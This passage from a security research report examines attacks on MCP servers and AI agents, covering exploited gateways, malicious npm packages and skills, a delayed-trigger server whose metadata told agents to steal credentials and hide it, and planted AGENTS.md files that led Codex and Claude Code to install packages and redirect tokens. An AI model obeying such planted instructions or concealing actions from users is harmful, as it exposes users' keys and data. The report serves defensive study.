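Attackers in the other cases mostly used methods they could repeat on many machines, but this one spent about a week on a single company. That effort makes sense when one server holds access for many customers, as a gateway does. Mittwald has not yet explained the flaw, so it is unclear whether it was specific to MCP or a common web error in an MCP server.

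### The timeline

| When it happened | When it became public | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early November 2025 | Early November 2025 | Scanners find GreyNoise's decoys | Discovery |
| January 3–9, 2026 | By January 11 | Attackers try command injection on MCP servers | Attempted exploitation |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | January 28 | Reconnaissance of MCP endpoints dominates Pillar's honeypot | Probably protocol-aware scanning |
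| March 2026 | April 13 | Attackers exploit nginx-ui, according to Recorded Future | Exploitation, without details |
| By June 8 | June 8 | CISA lists the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42271 | Exploitation |
| By June | June | Fernandez documents malware that calls MCP tools | Protocol-aware scanning and exploitation |
| Two weeks before mid-July | July 13 | 49 addresses send MCP messages to a small web host | Protocol-aware scanning |
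| May to July | After mid-July | 24 sources use the tools on an open decoy | Exploitation |
| By late August | August 26 | Microsoft reports a LiteLLM break-in | Exploitation, probably through MCP functions |
| October 27 to November 4 | November 7 | An attacker compromises 56 Mittwald customer projects | Exploitation |

The second column gives the dates a defender could have acted on. For nginx-ui, news of the attacks came at least 13 days after the reported exploitation. People who waited for confirmed attacks before installing the March 15 fix left their servers unpatched for four weeks.

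The table also depends on what companies chose to publish. Most of these reports come from businesses that sell protection against the attacks they describe. A company whose honeypot recorded little activity has less reason to publish the results, and more companies were watching MCP in July 2026 than in November 2025. Both factors would increase the number of reports even if attacks were not increasing. This bias can't explain everything, though. CISA has nothing to sell, Mittwald was itself breached, and Datadog tested malware that someone had already written.

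### What the attackers wanted

An attacker who breaks in through an MCP flaw may have no interest in agents or their tools, and may use the MCP server only because it is the easiest way to reach something else. Most of the evidence supports this explanation.

Microsoft's report offers the best comparison because only one of its three cases involved MCP. The second victim ran RAGFlow, which lets AI models search documents, and the third ran Kestra, which automates tasks. Microsoft attributes neither of these break-ins to an MCP flaw.

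| Software | Probable way in | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A flaw in its MCP test feature | Stole keys and database records, prepared the machine for mining |
| RAGFlow | Its exposed application, flaw unknown | Intercepted keys to AI providers |
| Kestra | A flaw in its login | Searched for passwords and keys, mined cryptocurrency |

Attackers wanted much the same things whether or not the software used MCP. In April, for example, attackers used a database flaw in LiteLLM to target the tables that store keys. In the later case, they used an MCP flaw to get into the same kind of database. Without that flaw, they would probably have tried another.

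Wiz saw attackers on its honeypots read LiteLLM's master key directly from the running program, which requires detailed knowledge of the software. In the same sessions, the attackers asked LiteLLM which AI model it was using. Wiz thinks they did this to decide whether to steal the key, use the model for free or leave. These methods were built specifically for LiteLLM and the keys it holds.

N4D is the strongest evidence that attackers are interested in MCP itself. Its developers wrote code for the protocol, put it ahead of every other method and recorded which victims had exploitable MCP tools. QiAnXin XLab describes the malware as aimed squarely at the MCP ecosystem. Yet its operators searched Shodan for AI programs such as Ollama and Langflow, and the list of searches includes none for MCP servers. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports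 that the operators claimed 3,811 different Amazon cloud keys on their dashboard. Of the last 100 entries in the dashboard's feed of stolen information, 47 were collections of credentials and 41 were lists of AI models. The dashboard shows what the operators thought worth counting, but they may have exaggerated their success, and it does not show how many keys came through MCP.

MCP tool calls probably rank first because they are convenient. The protocol made some valuable machines easier to find and enter, which was reason enough for attackers to write code for it. It therefore helps operators to ask what a stranger could reach through the server. These attackers gain very little from a server with no keys, no private data and no way to run commands, but they may spend a week on one that holds many customers' tokens.

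## How have attackers used malicious servers and planted instructions?

An attacker who can get people to install a malicious server doesn't need to find an exposed one. Attackers can also plant instructions where an agent will read them, such as in a project folder, so that the agent carries out the attack.

The attacker still has to persuade someone to install something, or get an agent to read instructions that its model will follow. Most documented cases rely on installation.

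### postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets and receipts. Postmark had put its official MCP server on GitHub but later said it had never published it on npm. In September 2025 a developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, counted 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

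The agent asked the tool to send an email and the tool sent it, so the attack did not require fooling the model. Because the tool's description did not change, neither pinning it nor scanning it would have caught this rug pull. Koi's software detected the change in the code's behaviour. When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that were already installed kept forwarding email until users removed them.

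The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on September 15 and released the malicious version on September 17, so all the clean versions appeared within about two days. This timeline does not fit the accounts from Koi and Postmark, which both describe an attacker who patiently built up trust, or Koi's warning about tools that stay legitimate "for months". The Postmark name probably attracted more users than the package's record did. The developer also looked genuine, with 31 other packages on npm and an active GitHub profile.

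Koi announced its discovery on September 25, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). Digitpatrox's *Unofficial Postmark MCP npm silently stole users' emails* also reports that the malicious version was online for about a week. Companies that waited two weeks before installing any new package would have avoided it, and so would anyone who used the official server from GitHub.

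Nobody knows how many people used the package. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, but The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643, which seems to be only about one week of downloads at that rate. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day by guessing that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, treating these as 300 organisations, and assuming that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count is a measurement, and it includes downloads by any automated systems that fetch new packages, so the true number of users could be far below 300.

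OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database, also records that version 1.0.16 sent email data to an outsider. But Koi does not name any organisation that lost email. The developer's motive is unknown, though Semgrep suggests he may have wanted one particular user's messages.

### MCP in other npm attacks

Semgrep concludes that the attacker used established methods for attacking software developers, "with a MCP twist". Several attacks in 2026 fit that description.

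- In February, attackers published npm packages with names resembling those of popular ones, including Claude Code's. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, found that the packages stole credentials and spread themselves, as earlier npm malware had done. They also installed a malicious MCP server on the victim's machine and registered it with coding assistants such as Cursor.
- In June, someone published a package called mcp-server-postgres, which imitated an official server for the Postgres database. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a script that ran during installation and sent the machine's name to an outside address. It worked even if the victim never started an agent.
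- In August, a self-spreading program infected more than 440 npm packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) reports that five GitHub repositories were still distributing infected settings files for coding tools five days later, and one of them held the code of a public MCP server.

One infected repository is weak evidence for the claim in OX's title that the program "evolves into MCP". Malware that spreads by itself through developers' projects will eventually reach some that happen to be MCP servers. The February attack is stronger evidence because the attackers wrote extra code to add an MCP server. Even in that attack, the malware was already running on the machine before MCP was involved.

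### Deadbugz

In August 2026 an attacker tried to spread a malicious MCP server by proposing it to open-source projects. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes the server, which was named "productivity-suite" and offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. Both worked normally at first. After each client's third tool call, the server changed the metadata it returned. The new metadata contained instructions for the agent to look for private login keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the user's command history and settings for the container manager Kubernetes, and to hide this from the user.

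The malicious text was in the server's code from the start, so the delay served only to get past inspection. A reviewer who connected, read the tool list and tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong. Pinning would reveal the change, but a client that pinned only the tool list could still miss part of the attack, because MCP servers can also offer ready-made prompts, and Fogel received the malicious text through one.

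On August 10, the attacker used one GitHub account to submit 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the server's web address to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two were for directory listings. If a maintainer had accepted one of the settings changes, the server could have reached people who opened that project with an agent.

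When Fogel reviewed the requests, maintainers had closed 19, left four open and merged none through GitHub, so there are no confirmed victims. The malicious prompt contained a Bitcoin address, but Fogel found no evidence of payment. The report does not show that a model would have obeyed the instructions, and the best recent models rarely follow similar ones in tests.

The attacker may not have been a serious criminal. The same account published the server's source code, including the three-call trigger, and its profile linked to an account on X. Deadbugz shows that somebody was willing to write and distribute an attack meant for agents, but not that such attacks are profitable.

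### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Developers leave instructions for coding agents in a text file called AGENTS.md, which OpenAI's Codex reads when it starts work in a trusted folder. On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. A coding agent followed it and tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package, but Forever's software stopped the agent before any of the attacker's code ran.

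This is better evidence of manipulation than the attacks Wiz recorded on its honeypots, because Forever saw what the agent did and also recovered the text. But it comes from a single machine, and the text arrived in a file, not through a tool protocol. Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click, which is a plausible explanation. The title of Forever's report, however, presents this as what attackers are doing.

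The high success rates come from Forever's later tests, described in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

| | Customer's machine | Codex tests | Claude Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the instructions | The attacker | The attacker | Forever's researchers |
| What the agent was meant to run or change | A malicious package | Usually a harmless program that opened a calculator | A setting that sent its requests to another server |
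| Result | Blocked before any code ran | Worked in more than 90% of attempts | Worked in about 50% of attempts |

Forever says that Codex "ran the malware" in more than 90% of attempts, but Codex ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The other results are still worrying, because an agent that installs a harmless program on a stranger's orders would probably install a harmful one. The file was long (13 KB) and dull, which seems to have helped the attack, since the agent refused when the researchers used a short request to install a package.

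Codex changed its own settings before it installed anything. The change applied to the whole computer, so every later session, in any project, ran the attacker's command. Registering a malicious stdio server would have this effect, but Help Net Security describes only the effect and does not identify the change as an MCP server. If it was one, the attacker got in through the text file and used MCP to stay on the machine.

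In the Claude Code attack, the researchers' file presented the new setting as a company's internal gateway. Once Claude Code had saved the setting, requests meant for Anthropic went to the researchers' server, along with the token that kept the user logged in. The researchers used that token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code during the same session.

Forever's figures for how many people are at risk are hard to interpret. It says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but in its summary for managers it says half of the companies had employees using these assistants at all. A company may be counted in either figure because of one employee, so the share of people at risk could be much smaller.

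Forever also calls the attack new, but NVIDIA had already demonstrated a related one on Codex in April 2026, in *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A malicious software library wrote an AGENTS.md file that told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave this out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not add much to the risk of using a compromised library, since the attacker could already run code. That reply was reasonable for NVIDIA's attack, but it does not apply to a website that can only save a text file.

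OpenAI and Anthropic should do more to protect users from these files, although according to Forever they have nothing to patch, because their agents are meant to obey the files. An agent could refuse to trust the Downloads folder, or ask the user before following an instruction file that had appeared since the last session.

### ClawHavoc and skills

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is a marketplace for its skills. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* describes a skill as a folder containing an instruction file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and other documents. The agent reads these files without going through an MCP server.

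In early February 2026, Koi Security (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc. The Hacker News (2026) lists a cryptocurrency wallet tracker and a video summariser among the skills' likely disguises. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so the number had more than doubled while the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

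Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes delivery methods for ClawHavoc in which the skill led to a command that downloaded the malware, with no MCP server involved. Describing the campaign as an attack on MCP confuses skills with MCP servers, which are a different way of extending an agent. Counting its hundreds of skills as malicious MCP servers would greatly inflate the total. The campaign is still relevant to MCP because MCP registries also let strangers publish things that other people's agents will use.

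It is also unclear how often the attackers fooled an agent rather than a person. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* says they registered as ClawHub developers, uploaded skills in bulk and tricked users into downloading the malware. Unit 42 describes instructions for the agent to run a command itself. The attackers did not need to know whether a person or an agent would enter the command, since it works either way.

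ClawHub responded with automatic screening, but between February and May Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One contained 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Two others, for users of a financial charting service, copied ClawHavoc's delivery method but used a new server and a different data stealer.

The remaining two schemes depended on agents. One skill posed as a financial adviser. Before answering any question, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. The other skill had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared fund. Its operator bought some of a new token at the lowest price, then used the fund to launch it. Outside buyers could then mistake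 the agents' activity for real demand. Both skills used the agent's own authority to make money, unlike ordinary password-stealing malware.

### What these attacks cost

Publishing a malicious package takes little effort. As Semgrep notes, anyone with an npm account can do it with a single command, and the postmark-mcp attacker only had to add one line to somebody else's code. Attackers have long used the same approach with browser extensions. People install an extension for a useful feature, and a later update can make it malicious. The ClawHavoc attackers did not have to write their own malware. They used Atomic Stealer, which its developers offer to other criminals as a service, according to Trend Micro.

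Suppose postmark-mcp took $500 worth of effort and only 1% of its downloads led to real use. The attacker would have had about 16 victims and would have needed to make about $31 from each to break even. With Koi's figure of 300 organisations, the attacker would have needed less than $2 from each. Attacks on open MCP servers can be equally cheap, so cost alone gives an attacker little reason to prefer one method over the other.

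The routes differ more in how the attacker gets victims. An attacker can scan the internet for every open server, but one who publishes a package has to wait for people to choose it. Once they do, the malicious code works nearly every time, and it runs on machines that may hold keys to many other systems. But researchers can expose a public attack quickly. Koi exposed postmark-mcp after about a week, and Fogel reported Deadbugz two days after the pull requests. Attackers can respond by uploading in bulk, because uploading hundreds of skills with the same malware takes little more effort than uploading one, and a few may escape notice.

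Attackers can also make a server look trustworthy, which costs more. *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain* (Stafford, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Straiker uncovered in February 2026. The attackers spent months preparing a copy of an MCP server for a health tracker. If their time was worth $5,000 a month, three months would cost $15,000, and 16 victims would have to bring in about $940 each to cover that. Such preparation makes sense for a popular tool or a few valuable victims, but not for most servers in a registry.

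Text that manipulates an agent requires different work from attackers, who have to write it for agents and test it on them. An attack that works on one agent may fail on another. Forever's successful attack on Claude Code was very different from the one on Codex, and a new model can make either useless. Testing is easy because attackers can run the same agents privately, but they may have to repeat it often. They can still reuse older work for the rest of the attack. For example, the AGENTS.md file was new, but it named a package from a campaign that had run for about two years.

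Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to write persuasive text, because a company's own instructions already point AI models to names the attacker can register. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 files that companies had put on their websites for AI models to read. Of these, 120 pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages under them. Within an hour, one of the packages had run and contacted their server.

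### Harm and profit

| Case | How far it got | Evidence of harm | Evidence of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | 1,643 downloads in total | Working email theft, number of victims unknown | None |
| ClawHavoc | Hundreds of skills on a live marketplace | Working malware, number of infections unknown | Indirect |
| Two money-making skills | Available on a live marketplace | Schemes built to exploit users or buyers, losses unknown | Clear motive, earnings unknown |
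| AGENTS.md file | One customer's machine | None, because security software stopped it | None |
| Deadbugz | No known installation | None | None |

The researchers' own tests, including Tenet Security's fake Sentry reports, show only what attackers could do.

The best sign that the attacks made money is that some attackers continued them, since criminals have little reason to maintain a method that earns nothing. Unit 42 found that a server from the early ClawHub campaigns was still in use, with new skills pointing to it, more than three months after the first public reports. But a server costs little to run, and attackers may also have used this one against people who had never used ClawHub.

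None of these cases has a confirmed victim count, unlike the Mittwald breach, where the count was 56 customer projects. This may be partly because a hosting company can trace a break-in to its own server and has customers to notify, while a person whose password is stolen may never connect the theft to a tool installed weeks earlier.

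## How can defenders judge a new interface before attacks appear?

Before anyone has attacked an interface, defenders have to rely on indirect evidence. They can consult lists of possible attacks, scores for known flaws, catalogues of flaws that attackers have used, internet scans and honeypots. None of these was designed to predict when attackers will start targeting a new kind of software, and each misses something important.

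### Threat lists

A threat list names the ways someone could attack a system. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 for MCP in *MCP-38*. They considered what an attacker could control or forge in each part of the protocol, then compared the results with existing lists. They grouped the threats by the kind of defence each one needs, such as checking tool descriptions or monitoring where data goes, which helps defenders plan.

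They also dropped any threat without documented evidence, but they counted a laboratory demonstration as evidence. The list therefore gives an attack that criminals use every day the same standing as one that has only worked in an experiment.

In their later work on MCPThreatHive, Shen and colleagues added risk scores that combine the severity of the impact (35%), the attack's success rate (30%), how long its effects last (20%) and how easy it is (15%). Multipliers then raise the scores of threats specific to agents. The increase is 20% for attacks that work through text the model reads. Direct prompt injection scores 8.55 out of 10 ("high") without the multiplier and the maximum of 10 ("critical") with it. Shen and colleagues chose these weights and let users change them. The formula omits how many servers an attacker can reach and what each is worth, and the 20% multiplier raises the scores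 of a kind of attack that criminals have so far used much less than ordinary flaws.

The MCP top ten from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, was still in beta in November 2026. It covers leaked secrets, growing permissions, tool poisoning, supply-chain attacks, command injection, prompt injection, weak authentication, poor logging, unapproved servers and over-shared context. Attackers have since used at least four of these (leaked secrets, supply-chain attacks, command injection and weak authentication). The list gives no frequencies, so defenders could not have used it to predict which would come first. It works better as a checklist, and the entry on unapproved servers is particularly useful because a company can't protect a server it doesn't know it has.

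### CVSS and EPSS

CVSS rates a flaw's severity from properties such as whether the attacker needs a password and how much control the flaw gives. It does not measure risk, as its documentation states and Empirical Security's *EPSS* points out, but many organisations still use it to decide what to patch first. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research that found little correlation between CVSS scores and recorded attacks. In that research, attacks on the web used only about 100 of some 50,000 known flaws.

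EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age and description, online mentions of it, and public exploit code. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with the common policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS.

| | CVSS 7 or above | EPSS v4, set to similar coverage |
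|---|---|---|
| Share of all scored CVEs to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of exploited flaws this would cover | 74.6% | About the same |
| Share of the fixes that address an exploited flaw | About 6% | 47% |

Picking half of all CVEs at random would cover about half of the exploited ones. CVSS does about 1.5 times as well as random selection, and EPSS about 12 times as well.

Empirical Security helps develop EPSS and sells support for it. An independent test, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), gave a more mixed result. It reconstructed the scores that new CVEs had 30 days after publication, selected 5% of the CVEs using each system's scores, and counted how many of those CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the following 180 days.

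| | CVEs from mid-March to December 2025 | CVEs from January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks allowed | 1,919 | 758 |
| CVEs that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, picked using CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Picked using EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

EPSS did far better in the 2025 group, where random picks would have found about two. The 2026 group is too small to show which system is better. CVSS also gives many flaws the same score. In 2025, 1,678 of its 1,919 picks came from a group tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo took the oldest of these first. No other way of choosing among the tied flaws would have found more than nine of the 40.

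A team that followed the CVSS ranking with this budget would probably have examined neither of the MCP flaws that attackers used. The nginx-ui flaw scored 9.8, but it was published in late March 2026, and that quarter's places for tied flaws were filled by those published up to February 11. The LiteLLM flaw, which let users run commands through an MCP test feature, scored 8.8, below the cut-off in both groups.

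Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 of EPSS. The current version, version 5, was released on June 15, 2026, and is better at ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. These scores are averages over more than 318,000 published CVEs, nearly all in older kinds of software, so they are only indirect evidence about a new protocol.

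EPSS may also react too late. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies which found that scores were often low when flaws entered CISA's catalogue, and one of them found that scores were sometimes missing. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw on June 8. CIRCL's entry gives an EPSS score of 54% for June 20 but none from before the listing, so it doesn't show whether EPSS would have given a warning. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that EPSS is biased towards flaws whose exploitation is commonly detected. This bias probably affects a new protocol more than most software, because few sensors cover it at first.

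Neither system covers attacks that have no CVE, such as those that use a poisoned tool description or a server its operator left open. The N4D malware, which calls tools on open MCP servers, would never have raised a score.

### Catalogues of exploited flaws

A listing in a KEV catalogue is strong evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but attacks can begin before the listing. For nginx-ui, they began at least 13 days earlier.

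Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts also show that most listings come early. Of the CVEs published from mid-March to December 2025, 92 were in CISA's catalogue within 30 days of publication and another 40 were added in the following 180 days, so about 70% of these listings came in the first month. A team that waits a month to see whether attackers target a flaw has missed the period when they are most likely to do so.

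A flaw's absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence than its presence. Empirical Security collects evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws of all ages every month, whereas CISA listed only those 132 of the almost 40,000 CVEs published over nine months. If the catalogue lists no flaws in an interface, attackers may have ignored the interface, or nobody may have monitored it for attacks.

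### What a silent honeypot proves

Internet scans show how many servers an attacker could reach, but they may start late. Censys began scanning for MCP servers only after the first reports of exploitation.

Honeypots can record attacks directly, but a honeypot that records none is easy to misread. Suppose attacks arrive at random at a steady rate of *r* per sensor-day, meaning one decoy running for one day. The chance of seeing none in *n* sensor-days is *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after a silent trial the 95% upper bound on the rate is

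*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If three decoys record no attacks over 30 days, or 90 sensor-days, the true rate could still be one attack per 30 sensor-days. Across 2,600 similar servers, roughly the number of nginx-ui copies that Pluto Security found online, that rate would mean about 87 attacks a day.

| Silent trial | Sensor-days | Highest plausible rate for one server | Attacks a day across 2,600 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
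| 3 decoys for 7 days | 21 | One in 7 days | 371 |
| 3 decoys for 30 days | 90 | One in 30 days | 87 |
| 3 decoys for 90 days | 270 | One in 90 days | 29 |
| 260 decoys for 30 days | 7,800 | One in 2,600 days | 1 |

The 30-day trial length is an assumption. GreyNoise's summary of its 2025 trial doesn't include the length or the number of decoys of each kind, so the true upper bound on the rate is unknown. Activity levelled off after the first few days, which suggests that the trial lasted more than a week.

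The formula also depends on assumptions that honeypots rarely meet:

- **Attacks are independent.** Criminals often attack in campaigns that reach every server they can find. Three decoys would then see much the same thing, and 30 days would count as about 30 sensor-days instead of 90. The bound rises to one attack in 10 days, or 260 a day across 2,600 servers.
- **The decoys resemble real servers.** GreyNoise's decoys differed from one another, and only one accepted requests from anyone. A decoy without valuable tools will also miss attackers who choose their targets by value.
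- **The decoys record every attack.** If they miss half, the bound doubles. N4D's operators avoid addresses that behave like honeypots.

A honeypot that records no attacks can still rule out frequent ones. In a later experiment summarised by OffSeq, 24 sources exploited an open MCP server between May and July 2026, an average of at least one every four days. At that rate, a similar decoy would have a 95% chance of recording an attack within 12 days. If GreyNoise's open decoy ran for two weeks and was equally attractive to attackers, attacks were almost certainly rarer in autumn 2025 than in summer 2026. GreyNoise therefore had reasonable grounds to conclude that attackers had noticed MCP but were not yet pursuing it, at least over the open internet.

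*Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* proposes another kind of decoy, a fake server listed in the MCP settings on a developer's machine. If an intruder reads the settings and tries to use the server, it sends an alert. The decoy only detects someone who has already broken in, so it is more useful for limiting damage than for predicting attacks.

### Looking back from November 2025

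GreyNoise (2025) announced its results on November 5, 2025. The table compares what defenders could have known about MCP that month with what happened afterward. The CVSS scores come from a timeline by AgentLair.

| Evidence | What was public in November 2025 | What it implied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat research | Demonstrations of tool poisoning, command injection and other attacks | Many attacks were possible | Attackers mostly used command injection and missing login checks |
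| CVSS | Scores of 9.4 for MCP Inspector and 9.6 for mcp-remote | These two flaws were urgent | The best-documented attacks used other flaws |
| EPSS | Scores for published flaws only | Nothing about flaws still to be found | The nginx-ui and LiteLLM flaws got CVEs in March and May 2026 |
| KEV catalogues | Nothing on the flaws that attackers later used | No warning | Listings in April and June 2026 |
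| Internet scans | Counts of registry entries, and no Censys count | Many servers, unknown exposure | Censys found more than 21,000 by May 2026 |
| Honeypots | No MCP attacks, but growing scanning | Few attacks so far, rising interest | Attempts at command injection in early January |
| Malicious packages | The theft of email by postmark-mcp | Attackers were already using this route | More malicious packages in 2026 |

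CVSS scores were highest for the wrong flaws because they don't account for how an attacker finds victims. The mcp-remote flaw works only on users who connect to a malicious server, and MCP Inspector is a tool for testing servers during development. An attacker seeking many victims gains more from a less severe flaw in a gateway that anyone can reach.

The honeypots gave the best picture of the current level of attacks, but that picture was out of date by early January. They also didn't cover malicious packages, so the claim "no attacks on MCP" would already have been false in November.

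From the available evidence, a careful defender could have predicted how the attacks would happen, but not when. GreyNoise wrote that the risk lay in implementation errors, which proved correct for most of the later attacks. That warning, the spread of MCP, and the keys its servers often held together suggested that attackers would use ordinary methods against badly protected servers.

This test favors the evidence because it includes only an interface that attackers later targeted. A fair test would also include interfaces that looked equally promising as targets but were left alone. Without them, the test can't show how often the same reasoning would raise a false alarm.

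### Warning signs

Based on the economic models, defenders can watch for signs that an attack would be cheap or profitable. Six of these signs are visible from outside a company or in its own records.

| Sign | Where to look | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Many reachable servers | Internet scans | Measured, but weak: ten times as many IoT devices went with 25% more use of an exploit |
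| High value per server | The keys, data and permissions each server holds | Cases only: LiteLLM and Mittwald |
| Easy exploitation | Whether a stranger needs a login, a victim's help or special code | Measured: attackers preferred simple flaws in both the Symantec and the IoT data |
| Public exploit code | Code repositories and researchers' reports | Partly measured: EPSS uses it, but its effect on new interfaces is unknown |
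| Scanning that speaks the protocol | Server logs and sensor networks | One case: MCP scanning rose before the first reported exploitation |
| A way to sell access | Criminal markets and misuse of stolen keys | Suggestive: a market existed, but with no proven link to MCP scanning |

Whether an attacker breaks even depends on how reachable a server is, how valuable it is to the attacker, and how easy it is to attack. Defenders can check all three on their own servers before any attacks are reported.

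The other signs show that an attacker's work has become easier or has already begun. *FORGE* notes that EPSS counts exploit code without testing it, so code should carry more weight if someone has shown that it works. Scanning is the easiest sign to overrate, since few of the sources that sent MCP messages to the open decoy in summer 2026 went on to attack it. A call to a tool is a much stronger signal than a request for the list of tools.

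In January 2026, Pillar Security described a market for stolen AI access that had existed before most attacks on MCP. Any interface that gives access to the same keys can supply that market, so defenders can ask what a thief could sell even if they don't know who the thief would be.

Attacks on related software may be a seventh sign. A decoy imitating Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack*. The sessions revealed two campaigns, one of which was cataloguing exposed language models. There were fewer attackers than sessions, but N4D's operators later looked for Ollama servers too, so the two targets attracted some of the same people.

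### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) released its guidance on MCP on May 20, 2026, as NSA (2026) announced. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) argues that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed. It criticises optional authentication, permissions that are too broad, approvals that do not cover later changes, and missing logs. It makes nine recommendations:

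1. Choose MCP projects that somebody still maintains, and review their code.
2. Separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections.
3. Check the parameters of every call, including whether they make sense in context.
4. Run tools in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible.
5. Sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter or replay them.
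6. Treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on.
7. Log every call with its parameters and the identity behind it.
8. Keep an inventory of MCP software and patch it.
9. Scan the organisation's own network for open, outdated or unapproved MCP servers.

The last of these would have been especially useful against N4D. Sandboxing and outgoing filters would have limited what an intruder could take through LiteLLM. Signing messages is harder because both client and server have to support it, and it does not protect a server that accepts requests from anyone. The NSA does not rank the nine measures by cost or urgency, so a small team has to rank them itself.

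The NSA's guidance came before most of the public evidence of attacks. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw 19 days later. The NSA describes its examples as risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world", but most appear to be researchers' demonstrations or newly disclosed flaws, and the NSA names no victims. In one example, researchers showed that a malicious server could make an agent reveal WhatsApp messages. The guidance is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of what attackers were doing in May.

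Three weeks earlier, the NSA had joined Australia's cyber security centre and other agencies in releasing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a broader guide to the risks of AI agents (NSA, 2026). The NSA refers readers to that guide for agents in general and covers MCP separately.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach of one server would cost $40,000. Taking the server off the public internet costs $400 in staff time, so it is worth doing if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 1 percentage point. A security product that costs $30,000 a year would have to lower that year's chance by more than 75 points, or by more than 1 point on each of 75 such servers.

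Defenders can justify easy precautions on very weak evidence. Requiring a login, removing unused keys, restricting outgoing connections and installing patches also protect against careless employees and attackers with no interest in MCP, so they are useful even if the predicted attacks never come.

Whether the expensive measures are worthwhile depends much more on how likely an attack is. Waiting has some value, because better evidence may arrive and the protocol may change in ways that a product bought for today's version doesn't suit. But defenders who wait for a public report accept the risk of attack until it appears, as the nginx-ui case showed.

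False alarms also take up defenders' time. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, a team using EPSS would have examined about 120 CVEs for each one that CISA later listed, and a team using CVSS about 380. At half an hour per CVE, that is 60 hours of work with EPSS and 190 with CVSS. Some of this work was probably useful, because some of the other flaws were probably exploited without being listed. But a team that spends its time on unlikely threats has less for probable ones, and its colleagues may stop responding to its warnings.

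Companies that sell protection bear little of this cost and gain from the alarm. Allodi and colleagues warn that advice to fix every severe flaw often leads to disproportionate measures that only address "threat inflation by security vendors". Official guidance can amplify the problem even when written in good faith. The NSA's references include reports from the security companies HiddenLayer, Invariant Labs and Oligo, and vendors can then cite the NSA. *The NSA Just Confirmed Enterprise Deployments are Outpacing Their Own Security* (Johnson, 2026), written for the data-software company CData, starts from the guidance and goes on to describe a secure way to deploy MCP. The researchers' reports, the guidance and the marketing are not three independent warnings, because they share some of the same evidence.

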